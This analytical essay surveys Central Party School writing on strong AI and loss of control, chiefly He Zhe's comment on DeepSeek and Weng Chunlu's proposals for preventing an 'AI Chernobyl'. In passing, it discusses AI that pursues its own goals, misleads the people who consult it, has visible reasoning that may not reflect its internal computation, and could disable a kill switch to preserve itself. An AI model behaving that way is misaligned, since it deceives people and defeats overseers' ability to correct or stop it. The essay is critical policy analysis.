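# Central Party School scholars on strong AI, loss of control and AI governance

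## The school, its publications and the Chinese vocabulary of advanced AI

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Communist Party of China's highest school for its officials. In 2018 it merged with the National Academy of Governance, which had trained civil servants, and its full name is now the Central Party School (National Academy of Governance). Its staff teach, do research and advise the leadership, and the school publishes a newspaper, *Study Times* (学习时报), as well as academic work. Some of its scholars have written about whether and how soon anyone could build AI that matches or surpasses human beings, whether people could keep control of it, and what the state should do. Examples include He Zhe's 2025 comment on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Weng Chunlu's 2025 paper on preventing an "AI Chernobyl".

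Readers abroad can easily overestimate the importance of these texts. Because the school is close to the Party leadership, its scholars can seem to have an official authority that they may not have. Several of the Chinese terms they use also have no exact English equivalent.

### A school for officials

Until 2018 the Party and the state each had a training academy. That year the Central Committee, the Party's central governing body, merged the two as part of a large reorganisation that shifted authority from the government to the Party. The plan, available in English in *Publication of the Full Text of the Plan for Deepening the Reform* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the new body as a single institution with two names, directly under the Central Committee. The school trains high- and middle-ranking officials and younger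 ones in reserve for promotion. It also studies and publicises Xi Jinping's political doctrine, advises the Central Committee on policy, and guides the party schools at every lower level of government.

The Central Committee revised the rules for all these schools in August 2025, and Hunan Daily (2025) printed most of the text. The rules set out who comes to Beijing and for how long. Officials whose appointments the Central Committee controls and officials at bureau-chief level generally attend refresher courses of at least two months. County Party secretaries come for at least three weeks, and younger officials rising through the ranks stay for at least four months. Topical seminars last three to five days and can include the country's most senior leaders. On 20 January 2026 Xi opened a seminar at the school for the leading officials of provinces and ministries, on the new five-year plan.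 Premier Li Qiang chaired the session and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended, according to Xinhua's *习近平在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班开班式上发表重要讲话* (2026).

Party schools at the city level and above must spend at least 70 per cent of each term's teaching hours on Party theory and "party-spirit education". That leaves at most 30 per cent for training officials in the practical work of their jobs, including how to handle risks. AI policy would most naturally fall under this training.

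The first working principle in the revised rules, as Guiyang Daily (2025) printed them, is that a party school must be "surnamed Party" (党校姓党), meaning that it belongs to the Party as a child belongs to the family whose name it bears. Xi, who was president of the school in 2008, made this the theme of an address to a national conference on party schools (*习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*). He argued that a school that did not bear the Party's name, or bore it badly, could not carry out the mission the Party had given it.

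Article 36 of the revised rules requires scholars at party schools to combine a firm political position with scientific exploration, and to keep political discipline. Article 40 defines the schools as a front line of the Party's ideological work and obliges them to speak up, and to speak "correctly", in books, periodicals and new media. Article 55 requires teachers to stay in line with the Central Committee in thought and action. The same rules ask for useful policy proposals and encourage bold innovation in theory, so the school's scholars are expected to do more than repeat slogans. Still, their work should not be read in the same way as work by academics at an independent university.

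### Bylines and what they are worth

The school founded *Study Times* in September 1999. The newspaper's web page of June 2016 describes it as the only paper in the Party devoted specially to study, with officials at all levels and intellectuals as its main readers. The page links to two sister publications, the school's academic journal and a magazine whose title means "Forum of Chinese Party and Government Officials". A catalogue from the vendor Oriprobe dates the academic journal, the *Journal of the Party School of the Central Committee of the C.P.C*, to 1997. Before the merger, the academy published its own journal, which the catalogue lists under the title *Journal of China National School of Administration*.

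When a faculty member writes for one of these publications, both the author and the editor work under the school's political rules. A faculty member who writes for an outside journal is still bound by those rules, but the editor works for another institution, so the article is not evidence of what the school's own editors would print.

Student papers are even weaker evidence. The school can admit master's and doctoral students, who may list it as their affiliation when they publish, even though they hold no post there. Officials taking its courses are also students, and the rules encourage them to join in the school's policy research. A county secretary on a three-week course and a doctoral candidate in philosophy could therefore both give the Central Party School as their affiliation.

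*Study Times* also publishes outside authors. The June 2016 page, for example, carries *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional Culture Is a Unique Strategic Resource") (Hsiung, 2016), an extract from a book about Xi, and the newspaper identifies the book's editor as American. The byline makes it clear that the article is not by the school's faculty. Outside authors who are Chinese are easier to mistake for faculty, and an essay on AI by a university professor or an engineer can be reported abroad as a warning from the Central Party School.

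A signed article shows that its author was willing to publish a view and an editor was willing to print it, but not that the school holds that view, much less that the Party's leaders share it or have read it. A lack of articles on a subject also shows very little, because the school advises the Party and the government directly as well, and that advice may not be made public.

The newspaper's owner has a duty to speak correctly, so an editor there who accepts an article that treats machines beyond human control as a serious possibility presumably sees no clash with the Party's line. An article under the name of the paper's editorial department carries more institutional weight. Beijing Institute of Technology's *深入贯彻中央八项规定精神学习教育”专题学习材料（第3期）* (2025), a set of study materials for staff and students from May 2025, includes one such article on the Party's style of work, alongside a text by Xi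 and a set of official regulations.

### Words for machines that match or exceed people

General AI (通用人工智能) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Chinese authors use the term both for today's large models, which write, translate and program, and for future human-level systems. The first use is natural in Chinese because 通用 is the ordinary word for "general-purpose". English speakers usually reserve "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for the second. A Chinese author who writes that general AI has arrived may therefore mean only that software has become versatile, not that it has reached the human level. Readers have to judge which is meant from what the author thinks such a system can do.

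Some Chinese scientists use the term in its strongest sense. In a 2024 interview, Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke of general AI and superintelligence together, as systems that might be so far above people that they would see humans "as humans see ants". The passage appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research and advocacy group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI.

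Strong AI (强人工智能) is AI that equals human intelligence, though some authors also require it to have consciousness or a will of its own. The difference matters for forecasts, because someone who thinks machines will never be conscious can deny that strong AI is possible and still expect machines to outperform people at every paid job. That denial also doesn't imply that AI will stay under control, since a system need not be conscious to act against instructions.

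Chinese sources also present self-awareness in machines as both a goal and a danger. Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, has named giving machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour as the third of three great challenges for his field, according to a profile in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 treats the awakening of self-awareness as a danger.

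Superintelligence (超级智能) is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Chinese academics now use the term, as in the title of *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The technological singularity (技术奇点) is a supposed point after which machine intelligence improves itself faster than people can follow or steer. The safety framework contains a similar warning that AI may make sudden and unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The passage does not mention self-improvement, however, so an author can cite it as official support for a fear of abrupt change, but not yet for the idea of a singularity.

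### Two senses of losing control

Most of the argument depends on the meaning of loss of control (失控), which is the least settled of the terms. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has tried to define it in a bilingual glossary, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry and found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. Authors treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they take control to be.

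Li distinguishes two senses of loss of control. In one, a system fails to operate by the rules or intentions that people set for it. In the other, people lose the ability to direct and manage the system. His own definition is met if either a system does not run towards the goals that humans intended or humans cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it.

The definition is very wide because either half is enough. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn because its designers specified its goal badly counts as a loss of control under the first half, even if an operator stops it at once. A trading system that does exactly what its owners want counts under the second half if it runs too fast for anyone to intervene should it stop doing so. The scenario that alarms writers on superintelligence, in which a capable system pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop it,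 satisfies both halves. An author who warns of 失控 (loss of control) may have any of these in mind.

The glossary also records the safety framework's use of "loss of control" for knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, rather than for AI systems. The worry is that extremists or terrorists could extract this knowledge from a model and defeat existing arms control systems. English-speaking specialists would normally classify this as misuse.

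As a lawyer, Li adds two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question. Li suggests that "the AI system" could replace the armed group in these tests. They would then give different results for any software agent that chooses its own steps. Its operator might well have overall control, having supplied the tools and planned the task, but almost no single step would pass the stricter test. Li offers the tests only by analogy and does not choose between them.

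### The leadership's line in 2025 and 2026

The positive counterpart of loss of control is controllability (可控), a term that can also mislead readers, as the official record of one meeting shows. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the head of the Party, held a collective study session on AI. These sessions are mostly a lecture by an expert, in this case Zheng Nanning, and end with remarks by Xi. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary, which appeared in English as *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives the Chinese text beside a fuller translation.

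Xi used 可控 twice, in different senses. He first called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, and for a system of AI hardware and software that is 自主可控, "autonomous and controllable". This means that China controls the technology and foreign suppliers cannot cut it off. He later called for laws, ethical standards, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", which refers to control of the AI itself. A chip could be controllable in the first sense and still run a system that is not controllable in the second. A search that treats every 可控 in Chinese policy as concern about runaway AI will therefore include a lot of industrial policy.

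Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks and challenges as well as unprecedented opportunities. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor thought his remarks on safety went further than those at the Politburo's previous AI session, in 2018, and perhaps further than anything Xi had said before. The contributor also noted that both experts who have lectured the Politburo on AI have been vocal about risk. Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, later co-wrote a paper on security risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). But leaders usually use these sessions to broadcast a view they have already formed, and the lectures follow months of preparation and rehearsals. The contributor saw no particular emphasis on AGI in this session, and the Chinese summary supports that reading, since it contains neither 通用人工智能 (AGI) nor 失控 (loss of control).

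The second word appeared fifteen months later, in Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) repeated the list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added that AI must always remain under human control. Near the end he spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). This time there is a full official text in both languages, with a slight difference between them. In the English, people must "constantly refine" such measures, while in the Chinese they must improve them more promptly the faster the technology advances. Xi thus tied the safeguards to the speed of development without asking for development to slow, and in the same speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

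He also called for a firm "bottom line" of safety (安全底线), which the English version reduces to "the line of security". The phrase is part of what the Party calls bottom-line thinking (底线思维), the habit of planning from a worst case that must be prevented.

The July 2026 wording was new compared with the April summary but not in Chinese official language, though this time the speaker had more authority. The safety framework already included a demand that AI always stay under human control and a warning about loss-of-control risks to human survival. Before the framework, in 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is control in Li's second sense.

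MIRI's compilation presents the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. That is a fair reading of Xi's demand for permanent human control, but it is more specific than what he said. He did not define 失控, which can also cover systems that merely behave in ways their makers did not intend. He asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, but he did not mention general AI, strong AI or superintelligence. A scholar at the school who writes about superhuman AI can therefore cite Xi for the duty to keep machines under human control, but has to supply the argument for any claim that such machines are possible or near.

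## He Zhe on general AI and the state

He Zhe (何哲), a professor in the school's department of national governance, studies government rather than computing. In 2016 the journal 行政管理改革 ("Administrative Reform") published his article on how government should adapt to AI. It is unclear from the title whether he then expected machines to surpass people. More of his thinking appears in his 2025 comment on DeepSeek, part of a forum in the journal *E-Government* (电子政务) on the company's breakthrough and what it meant for governance.

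DeepSeek had released its R1 model early that year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the model put Chinese AI at the global frontier and gave China's leaders new confidence. They invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster, and promised to improve the country's AI laws. The Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu (汪行福) noted in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) that some web portals, cloud platforms and government systems had connected to DeepSeek's models by March. He Zhe's main proposal, a body of law on what may connect to a large model, therefore concerned something government offices were already doing.

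### AI supplied like electricity

Later in the comment, He Zhe predicts that people and machines will be able to draw on AI almost anywhere, as they now draw on the electricity grid. He calls this efficient and "almost inevitable" (几乎必然).

The comparison is about how intelligence would reach its users. A kettle does not need its own generator because it draws power from a distant station. In the same way, a pair of glasses or a household robot would not need its own powerful computer because it would connect to a large model in a data centre.

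He Zhe expects that as suppliers of this service compete, the standards for connecting to it will converge, first among companies and eventually at the level of the state. With this computing infrastructure, a maker of wearable devices could switch from one company's model to another's without redesigning the product, just as a kettle works with electricity from any power station.

It is less clear what the standards should contain. They might cover only compatibility, like the shape of a plug. They might also require every supplier to record what connected devices do, or to cut off a device on demand, which would make them a means of control as well as a convenience. He Zhe presents their convergence as a result of competition and does not explicitly give them a safety function.

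"Almost inevitable" is also a strong phrase for something that depends partly on policy. If local governments connect their systems to large models because the leadership has encouraged them to, the leadership could slow or reverse the spread of AI. He Zhe's prediction may well be right, but it isn't evidence that the state has no choice.

DeepSeek fits the grid picture imperfectly because the company released its models free and as open source, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without buying the service from a central supplier. In *DeepSeek*, the comment that follows He Zhe's in the forum, Qiu Lin (邱林), who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, responds to the same event with a different prediction. Qiu expects every government department to be able to run its own large model, and every citizen's phone to connect to a personal one with its own store of knowledge.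 The departments' models would then deal with the citizens' models. In the grid analogy, these models would be private generators. The two arrangements could exist side by side, since many people would still find it cheaper to buy AI than to run it. But regulating the central suppliers would not regulate privately run models, which weakens He Zhe's legal proposal.

### What "general AI" means in his argument

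He Zhe concludes that the emergence of a group of Chinese large models gives China and other countries a solid technical base for a "general AI society" (通用人工智能社会). This is a much larger claim if by "general AI" he means future human-level systems rather than today's versatile models.

In *人工智能在行政治理中的作用及其法律控制*, a study of AI in public administration, Song Hualin and Meng Limian (2018) use the stricter sense, dividing AI by level of development into weak, general and super. Such a ranking often comes with a theory of progress that Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, calls the continuity thesis. It holds that machines first imitate people, then equal them and finally surpass them, with each stage growing out of the one before. One version compares the process to climbing a ladder whose rungs include programmable computers, machine learning, deep learning and models tuned to follow instructions.

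If He Zhe accepted the continuity thesis, he could mean that DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals are a step toward human-level machines. But he would then need a reason to think that further steps will reach that level. Yang, of Fudan University, doubts that they will. Yang argues that AI development is not fully continuous and compares it to a rock that has cracks running through it but has not yet split.

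In the looser sense, a general AI society is one where versatile models are available to everyone for all sorts of purposes, whether or not any of them equals a human being. Teng Yan, Wang Guoyu and Wang Yingchun (2022), in *通用模型的伦理与治理*, used the term "general models" (通用模型) this way, for systems that developers were already building and applying. They discussed problems of present-day software, including bias, toxic output, privacy and environmental impact.

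He Zhe's reasons better suit the looser sense of general AI, as a versatile tool. He argues that the Chinese models offer new products and options that are efficient and cheap. Low prices help such a tool spread through a society, as they helped electricity spread, but they are not evidence that anyone can build a machine with the full range of human abilities. His remarks about DeepSeek therefore support his conclusion fairly well in the looser sense, but fall far short in the stricter one.

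One of He Zhe's remarks goes beyond present-day software. He imagines a robot dog, or even a tree, that could interact with people through a connection to a large model and be "smarter than humans" (比人类还要聪明). He apparently regards machines that outdo people as possible, and as familiar enough to need no argument. But the phrase could describe a system that knows more facts than any person and answers faster, or one that surpasses people in nearly everything. The remark is weak evidence that he expects superintelligence, because he makes it only in passing, while discussing which objects should have a connection. He would probably have given superintelligence more space if he had meant to announce its arrival.

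In these passages, He Zhe writes confidently of "the future" and of what is "inevitable", but he gives no date for the grid, the general AI society or machines that are smarter than people. Qiu, who also appears in the forum, is a little more specific about when AI's social effects will come, though not about human-level machines. Qiu thinks that over the next five to ten years government and society will have to spend heavily on helping people whose sense of purpose suffers when AI takes their jobs.

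### People, robots, dogs and trees

He Zhe wants legislation to cover the situations in which people use general AI and the "subjects of access" (接入主体), meaning whoever or whatever connects to it. The second category is unusual because it includes both people and objects. He Zhe is more worried about some kinds of subject than others.

He Zhe thinks it inevitable that people will connect to large models through wearable devices and brain interfaces, which link the nervous system to a computer. He is also sure that the public will accept humanoid robots with such a connection. He has doubts about connecting every digital device, and here he brings in the robot dog and the tree. The tree example follows from the grid picture. With a few sensors, a loudspeaker and a connection, a tree could hold a conversation, with all the intelligence coming from a model elsewhere. Almost any object could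 become a clever companion in this way.

He Zhe is concerned that such objects would seriously challenge traditional ways of life and the existing social order. He does not suggest that the tree would be dangerous. His ranking makes sense as a guide to what people would find strange. People have a rough idea of how to treat a machine that looks like a person, but they have no customs for dealing with a tree that knows more than they do.

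The ranking is close to backwards as a guide to physical danger. A humanoid robot can open doors, use tools and lift heavy things, while a tree with a loudspeaker can only talk. Brain interfaces raise even more serious questions, because a fault or intrusion could directly affect a person's body. Yet He Zhe treats these two kinds of connection as inevitable or sure to be accepted, and is cautious only about the ones that would look oddest. A law that followed his examples would focus mostly on some of the least harmful devices.

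His examples of doubtful connections also leave out government offices, although some had already adopted DeepSeek. Qiu cites reports that Shenzhen's government system had taken on 70 "AI civil servants", which draft documents and identify unlawful conduct, and claims that they finish in two minutes work that used to take two days. Song and Meng had warned years earlier that using AI in administration might weaken the government's own capacity for control, in addition to the more familiar risks of discrimination and loss of privacy. They wanted the law to require due process when it is used. An official's reliance on a model to decide someone's benefits or taxes surely deserves at least as much attention as some of his examples.

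He Zhe recommends that lawmakers take up the new situations one at a time (一事一议) and cautiously make laws and rules for each. This has some merit, because nobody knows which of these devices will catch on, and a general statute written today might ban harmless things and miss harmful ones. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, supports part of his approach. It criticises treating AI as uniform and calling for early, strict and comprehensive regulation out of anxiety about every risk at once. It argues that regulation should instead take account of a technology's stage of development, what it can do and where people use it.

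The same article offers a criterion that He Zhe's list lacks. The Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, combines 智, roughly "intelligence" or "wisdom", with 能, "ability". The article traces many of the risks of AI to a mismatch between the two, and proposes that regulation fit both to the task. A legislator who applied this criterion to He Zhe's examples would ask how much each device can do and whether its judgement is good enough for the job, and would need to scrutinise the humanoid robot much more closely than the tree.

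A more serious objection to legislating case by case is that the state may be too slow and know too little to do it. Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓) (2025), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance") that regulators understand complicated, particular situations much less well than the organisations and individuals in them. Jiang adds that businesses and engineers have stronger incentives to develop technology than officials have to govern it, and that central rules take a long time to form. Jiang is criticising centralised regulation in general, but the objection applies especially to He Zhe's proposal. The state would have to deliberate and make rules separately for each new kind of connected device, which is the sort of particular situation that regulators understand least.

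Jiang would prefer that groups with similar aims and abilities agree on common rules and use technical means to assure one another that they are following them. Concern for reputation, competitive pressure and shared norms among engineers would give companies reasons to join. Makers of household robots, for example, might agree on what a robot may record in someone's home long before a legislature took up the subject.

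He Zhe also expects standards to begin with companies and gradually become uniform across the country. Jiang wants a network of many communities that differ in size and rules. Uniform standards make it easier for devices to work together and for the state to inspect them, while varied rules let people correct a bad one without changing the whole system. Neither scholar would leave everything to industry. Jiang considers central public authority indispensable where AI causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values, which would include a system that defied its operators.

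### When the fault is in the model

He Zhe designed his access rules to address social disruption. They could also reduce some kinds of misuse, for example by keeping large models away from certain equipment or blocking certain users from connecting. It is much less clear that they would help if a model began to act against the people who run it.

Access rules would help a little. A model can move physical objects only through equipment it can reach, so a law that kept models away from power stations or weapons would limit the damage. Someone can also break the connection at a point of access, so access rules can preserve some of the ability to intervene, on which Li Qiang's definition of loss of control depends.

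They do nothing about the system's goals. If a model pursues ends that its makers did not intend, the grid carries that fault to every device that uses the model, which could mean every approved device in the country at the same time. Approval can also become out of date. When a supplier replaces its model with a more capable one, a robot dog that passed inspection last year becomes more capable too, even though its hardware has not changed.

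A misbehaving model might not need a robot, because it could mislead the people who consult it into acting on its behalf, and He Zhe considers human access inevitable. Open-source models are another gap, because someone who runs a private copy may never pass through a regulated point of access. If access rules were the main defence against a hostile system, they would have to cover ordinary conversation and private computers as well as unusual devices.

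He Zhe does not take up this problem in his discussion of access, and his analogy with electricity makes it easy to miss. Electricity can injure people, but it has no goals, so safety rules can concentrate on wiring, appliances and users. Yang criticises the continuity thesis and identifies the change from tool to agent as one of the breaks in the development of AI. He thinks that superintelligence would be a new kind of actor, an "other" in relation to human beings. If Yang is right, the analogy will suit AI only as long as AI remains a tool, and neither he nor He Zhe establishes when it would stop being one.

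Qiu warns against assuming that AI will always revolve around people and serve them, a "human-centrism" that resembles the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. Qiu expects AI to develop a motive to serve itself once it surpasses human intelligence. The argument does not support so strong a claim, because greater intelligence does not obviously produce self-interest and Qiu describes no mechanism connecting them. However, the case against relying on access rules only requires that such a motive be possible.

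Qiu's remedy is a small group of human officials who sit on ethics committees, set the rules for AI civil servants and make sure that the systems continue to serve society. They would also act as "final interveners" when AI could not reach a decision or met a complicated problem. This second role has an obvious weakness, because a system that is confident in a wrong decision, or is pursuing its own goals, has no reason to call for human help.

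CUHK's *Can machines do the work of civil servants?* (2025), an extract from a newspaper article with much the same argument, comes closer to proposing a safeguard. It calls the belief that AI will always act in humanity's interest "dangerously naïve" and recommends that ethics committees audit AI systems. These audits would examine the system itself and would work well alongside He Zhe's rules, which examine what connects to it, provided that the auditors could recognise dangerous goals. That would be hard for a committee overseeing something more intelligent than its members.

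Doubts about ordinary regulation predate DeepSeek. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, argued that existing ways of governing risk could do little to contain the future dangers of strong AI, partly because ethical constraints could fail, companies could fail to regulate themselves, and the culture of innovation recognises no forbidden areas. The possible failure of self-regulation is a problem for He Zhe's view, since he expects the standards for access to begin with companies. If companies will not restrain themselves, early standards will probably reflect what is convenient to sell, and the state will inherit them.

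A critic from the opposite direction would say that He Zhe was right to concentrate on society. Federico Cugurullo (2026) calls the uncontrollability of AI a myth in *人工智能的隐晦政治*, the Chinese translation of a Marxist critique of AI alignment. Cugurullo argues that a few powerful interests control how AI is made and spread, and that the public has no democratic say in their decisions. In response, Cugurullo wants citizens to take part in directing the development of AI, or in stopping it from the outset.

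This argument does not rule out loss of control, because a small group could dominate a system's development and still fail to make it behave as they intended. It also raises a question about the grid, since whoever runs the large models would have great influence over everyone who connects to them. He Zhe expects suppliers to compete, which partly answers this question. Qiu is more optimistic and argues that, because of cheap, open models, deploying AI is already no longer the privilege of a few giants. But deploying a model is much easier than training one, and everyone who downloads a model also gets any faults its maker left in it.

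## Weng Chunlu's plan for preventing an "AI Chernobyl"

Weng Chunlu (翁春露, born 1998) was a doctoral student in the school's department of politics and law when he published *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance") in *China Soft Science* (中国软科学) in 2025. He studies national security policy and the rule of law. The paper is weak evidence of the school's own views because it is a student's work in an outside journal.

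Weng Chunlu asks how to prevent AI from causing a disaster comparable to the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Drawing on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, he starts from the idea that modernisation is "reflexive" (自反性), meaning that it produces the things that obstruct it. Nuclear power was a great achievement of modern industry and led to Chernobyl. AI is another such achievement, so Weng thinks it could also lead to a disaster on that scale.

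Weng approaches the problem through the Party's bottom-line thinking, but he does not claim the Party's authority for his proposals. His references include Marx, but no speech by Xi and no official Chinese document on AI.

### From two steps to four

According to Weng, governments usually deal with risk in two steps. In the "process" step, officials watch a danger develop and decide whether to intervene. In the "result" step, they choose measures to suit the harm they expect. In a sudden crisis, they tend to act fast to restore order and only later repair the damage their measures have done to people's rights. Weng criticizes AI safety research for adopting this approach, which leaves out something at both the beginning and the end.

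It leaves out the starting point, the "subject" (主体), which is whoever or whatever gives rise to the risk. Weng argues that rules on biological, data or network security become mere declarations if they place little real responsibility on laboratories, data handlers and network operators. It also treats the harm as the end point, whereas Weng thinks the harm starts a new process whose effects may last for generations. He therefore proposes a sequence of four steps: subject, process, result and process again.

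Examining the subject should help officials fit their measures to the particular features of AI. Following the process should let them intervene before harm occurs, and planning for the result should limit any harm they fail to prevent. The return to process adds a duty to stop today's harm from reaching later generations.

However, Weng uses "subject" in two senses. When he criticises existing rules, the subjects are people and organisations that can be fined or lose a licence. When he discusses AI, the subject is mostly the AI system itself, with its opaque reasoning and fast decisions. A regulator needs to examine both, but in different ways. Testing a model reveals little about whether its maker ignores warnings, and a regulator that punishes the maker still won't know why the model behaved as it did.

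Weng's charge against earlier research is also too broad, as his own survey shows. He cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that does examine the subject, using an imaginary cleaning robot to show how a badly specified goal can lead a machine to act against its designers' intentions. He also mentions scholars who want public bodies to test an algorithm for unequal effects before using it, rather than wait for a process to unfold. His sequence is more convincing as a checklist for officials than as a correction of the whole field.

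### Black swans and grey rhinos

Weng distinguishes "black swans", sudden crises that people could hardly have foreseen, from "grey rhinos", visible dangers that build up gradually. His black swans include a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and crashes, and a medical system that makes a fatal diagnosis for reasons nobody can trace. Such systems learn from data and store what they learn in huge numbers of internal values, so they may reach decisions in ways their designers never imagined. The grey rhinos include racial bias in face recognition, and social media feeds that confine people to opinions they already hold. These problems were visible early on, but companies had commercial reasons to excuse them and people became used to them.

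Chinese officials would find the distinction familiar. Explaining in 2013 why China needed a national security commission, Xi warned that both foreseeable and unforeseeable risks were clearly increasing, according to an extract in *学习参考* (2025), a set of study materials from Lanzhou University.

Weng's examples do not divide so neatly. Engineers know that image recognition can misread a sign, so a crash of this kind is foreseeable even if its date and place are not. The same is true of Chernobyl, where the explosion was a surprise although the danger of putting output before safety was foreseeable. Vzglyad's *Каким может быть «Чернобыль» искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian opinion column, notes that the accident happened during a night-time test, after the operators had put off the daytime shutdown because the grid needed electricity. The column describes the same pressure in the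 global AI race. This may be the most instructive parallel, but Weng does not use it because he never describes what happened at Chernobyl.

Weng traces both forms of risk to the same causes. People and machines acquire knowledge differently, so a doctor may not understand why a system trained on millions of cases treats a rare symptom as decisive. He also expects people who can no longer do without AI to waver between obeying it blindly and distrusting it.

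The other cause is that AI can make decisions that nobody can reverse. A car may detect a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for a person to correct a faulty sensor. Small errors can then grow, because a system that learns from rewards may turn a mistake into a habit, and its actions change the conditions it faces next. Groups of AI systems may also behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying one of them.

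Speed and irreversibility can occur separately, though Weng treats them as nearly the same thing. An exchange can sometimes cancel trades that a program made in milliseconds, while a ministry may take years over a decision that it can never undo. A system's reaction time does not determine whether people can repair its effects, which is the important question for his purposes.

### Transparency

Weng begins the argument for transparency with the difficulty of assigning blame. If biased data lead a medical system to recommend the wrong treatment, the data supplier, the engineers, the hospital or all of them may be at fault. The system has no legal personality, and its designers could not fully foresee its behaviour. Weng wants to make visible how the algorithm reaches decisions, what the system intends when it deals with a user, and where its data come from and go.

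Weng proposes that independent specialists audit algorithms, using standard tools to trace each point in a decision. Companies would not have to publish their source code. He compares this to building rules that require fire exits. Architects have to plan the exits from the start because an inspector will look for them, and developers who expect an audit would likewise have to design systems that people can understand.

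A system would show users its important decisions, explain them and warn people who repeatedly operate it wrongly. For example, a car that brakes suddenly might announce that it has detected a fast-moving object. A passenger who thinks the car is mistaken could correct it with a feedback button.

Data would carry a "digital identity card" recording when they were collected, what uses were authorised and where they went afterwards. Someone who found that an insurer was using heart-rate data from their wristband could demand that it stop. Weng also wants proof that deleted data are gone, and suggests using technologies such as blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. A blockchain could show that a company had recorded a deletion, but it could not prove that no copies remained.

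These proposals rely on much that Weng earlier called difficult. If a system's knowledge is tacit and it cannot explain its own decisions, an auditor with standard tools may not be able to trace them either. Any reasons it displays may also be incomplete. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026), an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, notes that the visible steps of "reasoning" models may not fully reflect their internal computation. The passenger's button can improve the car's later behaviour, but if the car really decides in a tenth of a second, no passenger will press it in time.

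### Prevention

Weng wants designers to treat the worst case as certain, even if they think it unlikely. He defines it as the collapse of values, science and technology, and social order after AI has escaped human control. He also wants designers to assume that the system would keep getting worse after that.

One argument for planning this way is that experts may never agree on how likely runaway AI is. Liu Yidong (2024), in *底线思维与科技审度*, a study of high-risk technology from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recommends bottom-line thinking when people lack a consensus and therefore discuss without deciding. A government that waited for agreement might have no defences if the pessimists were right.

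Officials could not follow this rule literally, though, because if every conceivable catastrophe were certain, they would have no way to decide which to guard against first or how much to spend. Weng also wants to balance safety and efficiency, which would make little sense if collapse were certain. It is more reasonable to read him as asking for some defences that would work in the worst case, whatever its probability, much as engineers build dams to withstand floods they don't expect to see.

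Weng's main tool is the safety threshold, which he defines as the last point in a particular system's development at which people can still control its risks. He wants the threshold to "breathe", changing in response to monitoring of the system, its surroundings and past incidents, because a fixed threshold may be too strict in some conditions and useless in others. The system's operators would have to justify each change to outsiders and show users the current level of safety.

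Weng gives no number for any threshold, nor does he specify a unit of measurement, a formula for adjusting thresholds or a body to set them. A regulator could not apply his definition as it stands, because it depends on already knowing whether people can still control a system, which is what the threshold is supposed to show. A workable version would need measurable signs, such as how long a system can act without supervision or how often it evades restrictions in tests.

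A company in a hurry could also abuse a movable limit by finding reasons to relax it. As a safeguard, Weng wants users to receive compensation when an adjustment makes the service worse, but this would give companies a financial reason not to tighten the limit.

For the worst case, Weng proposes monitoring a system's underlying decision-making as well as its output, and building in an ethical check that the system cannot bypass. Important systems would also have a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker. He summarises the idea as "loss of control means self-destruction" (失控即自毁) and hopes that the threat would force AI to hold back before control is lost. The threat would not deter a system that does not try to preserve itself, and a system that does would have a reason to disable the cut-off.

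The accompanying rules would classify models that can write code on their own as high-risk and require monthly "cognitive audits" of them. Firms that operate robots would pay a deposit proportional to the worst damage the machines could do, and developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme harm. Weng also wants any region that detects an extreme risk to be able to freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide. He does not explain what evidence would justify a freeze, who would enforce it or how it would reach private copies, which also escape He Zhe's access rules. A government could use a false alarm to stop a rival's industry.

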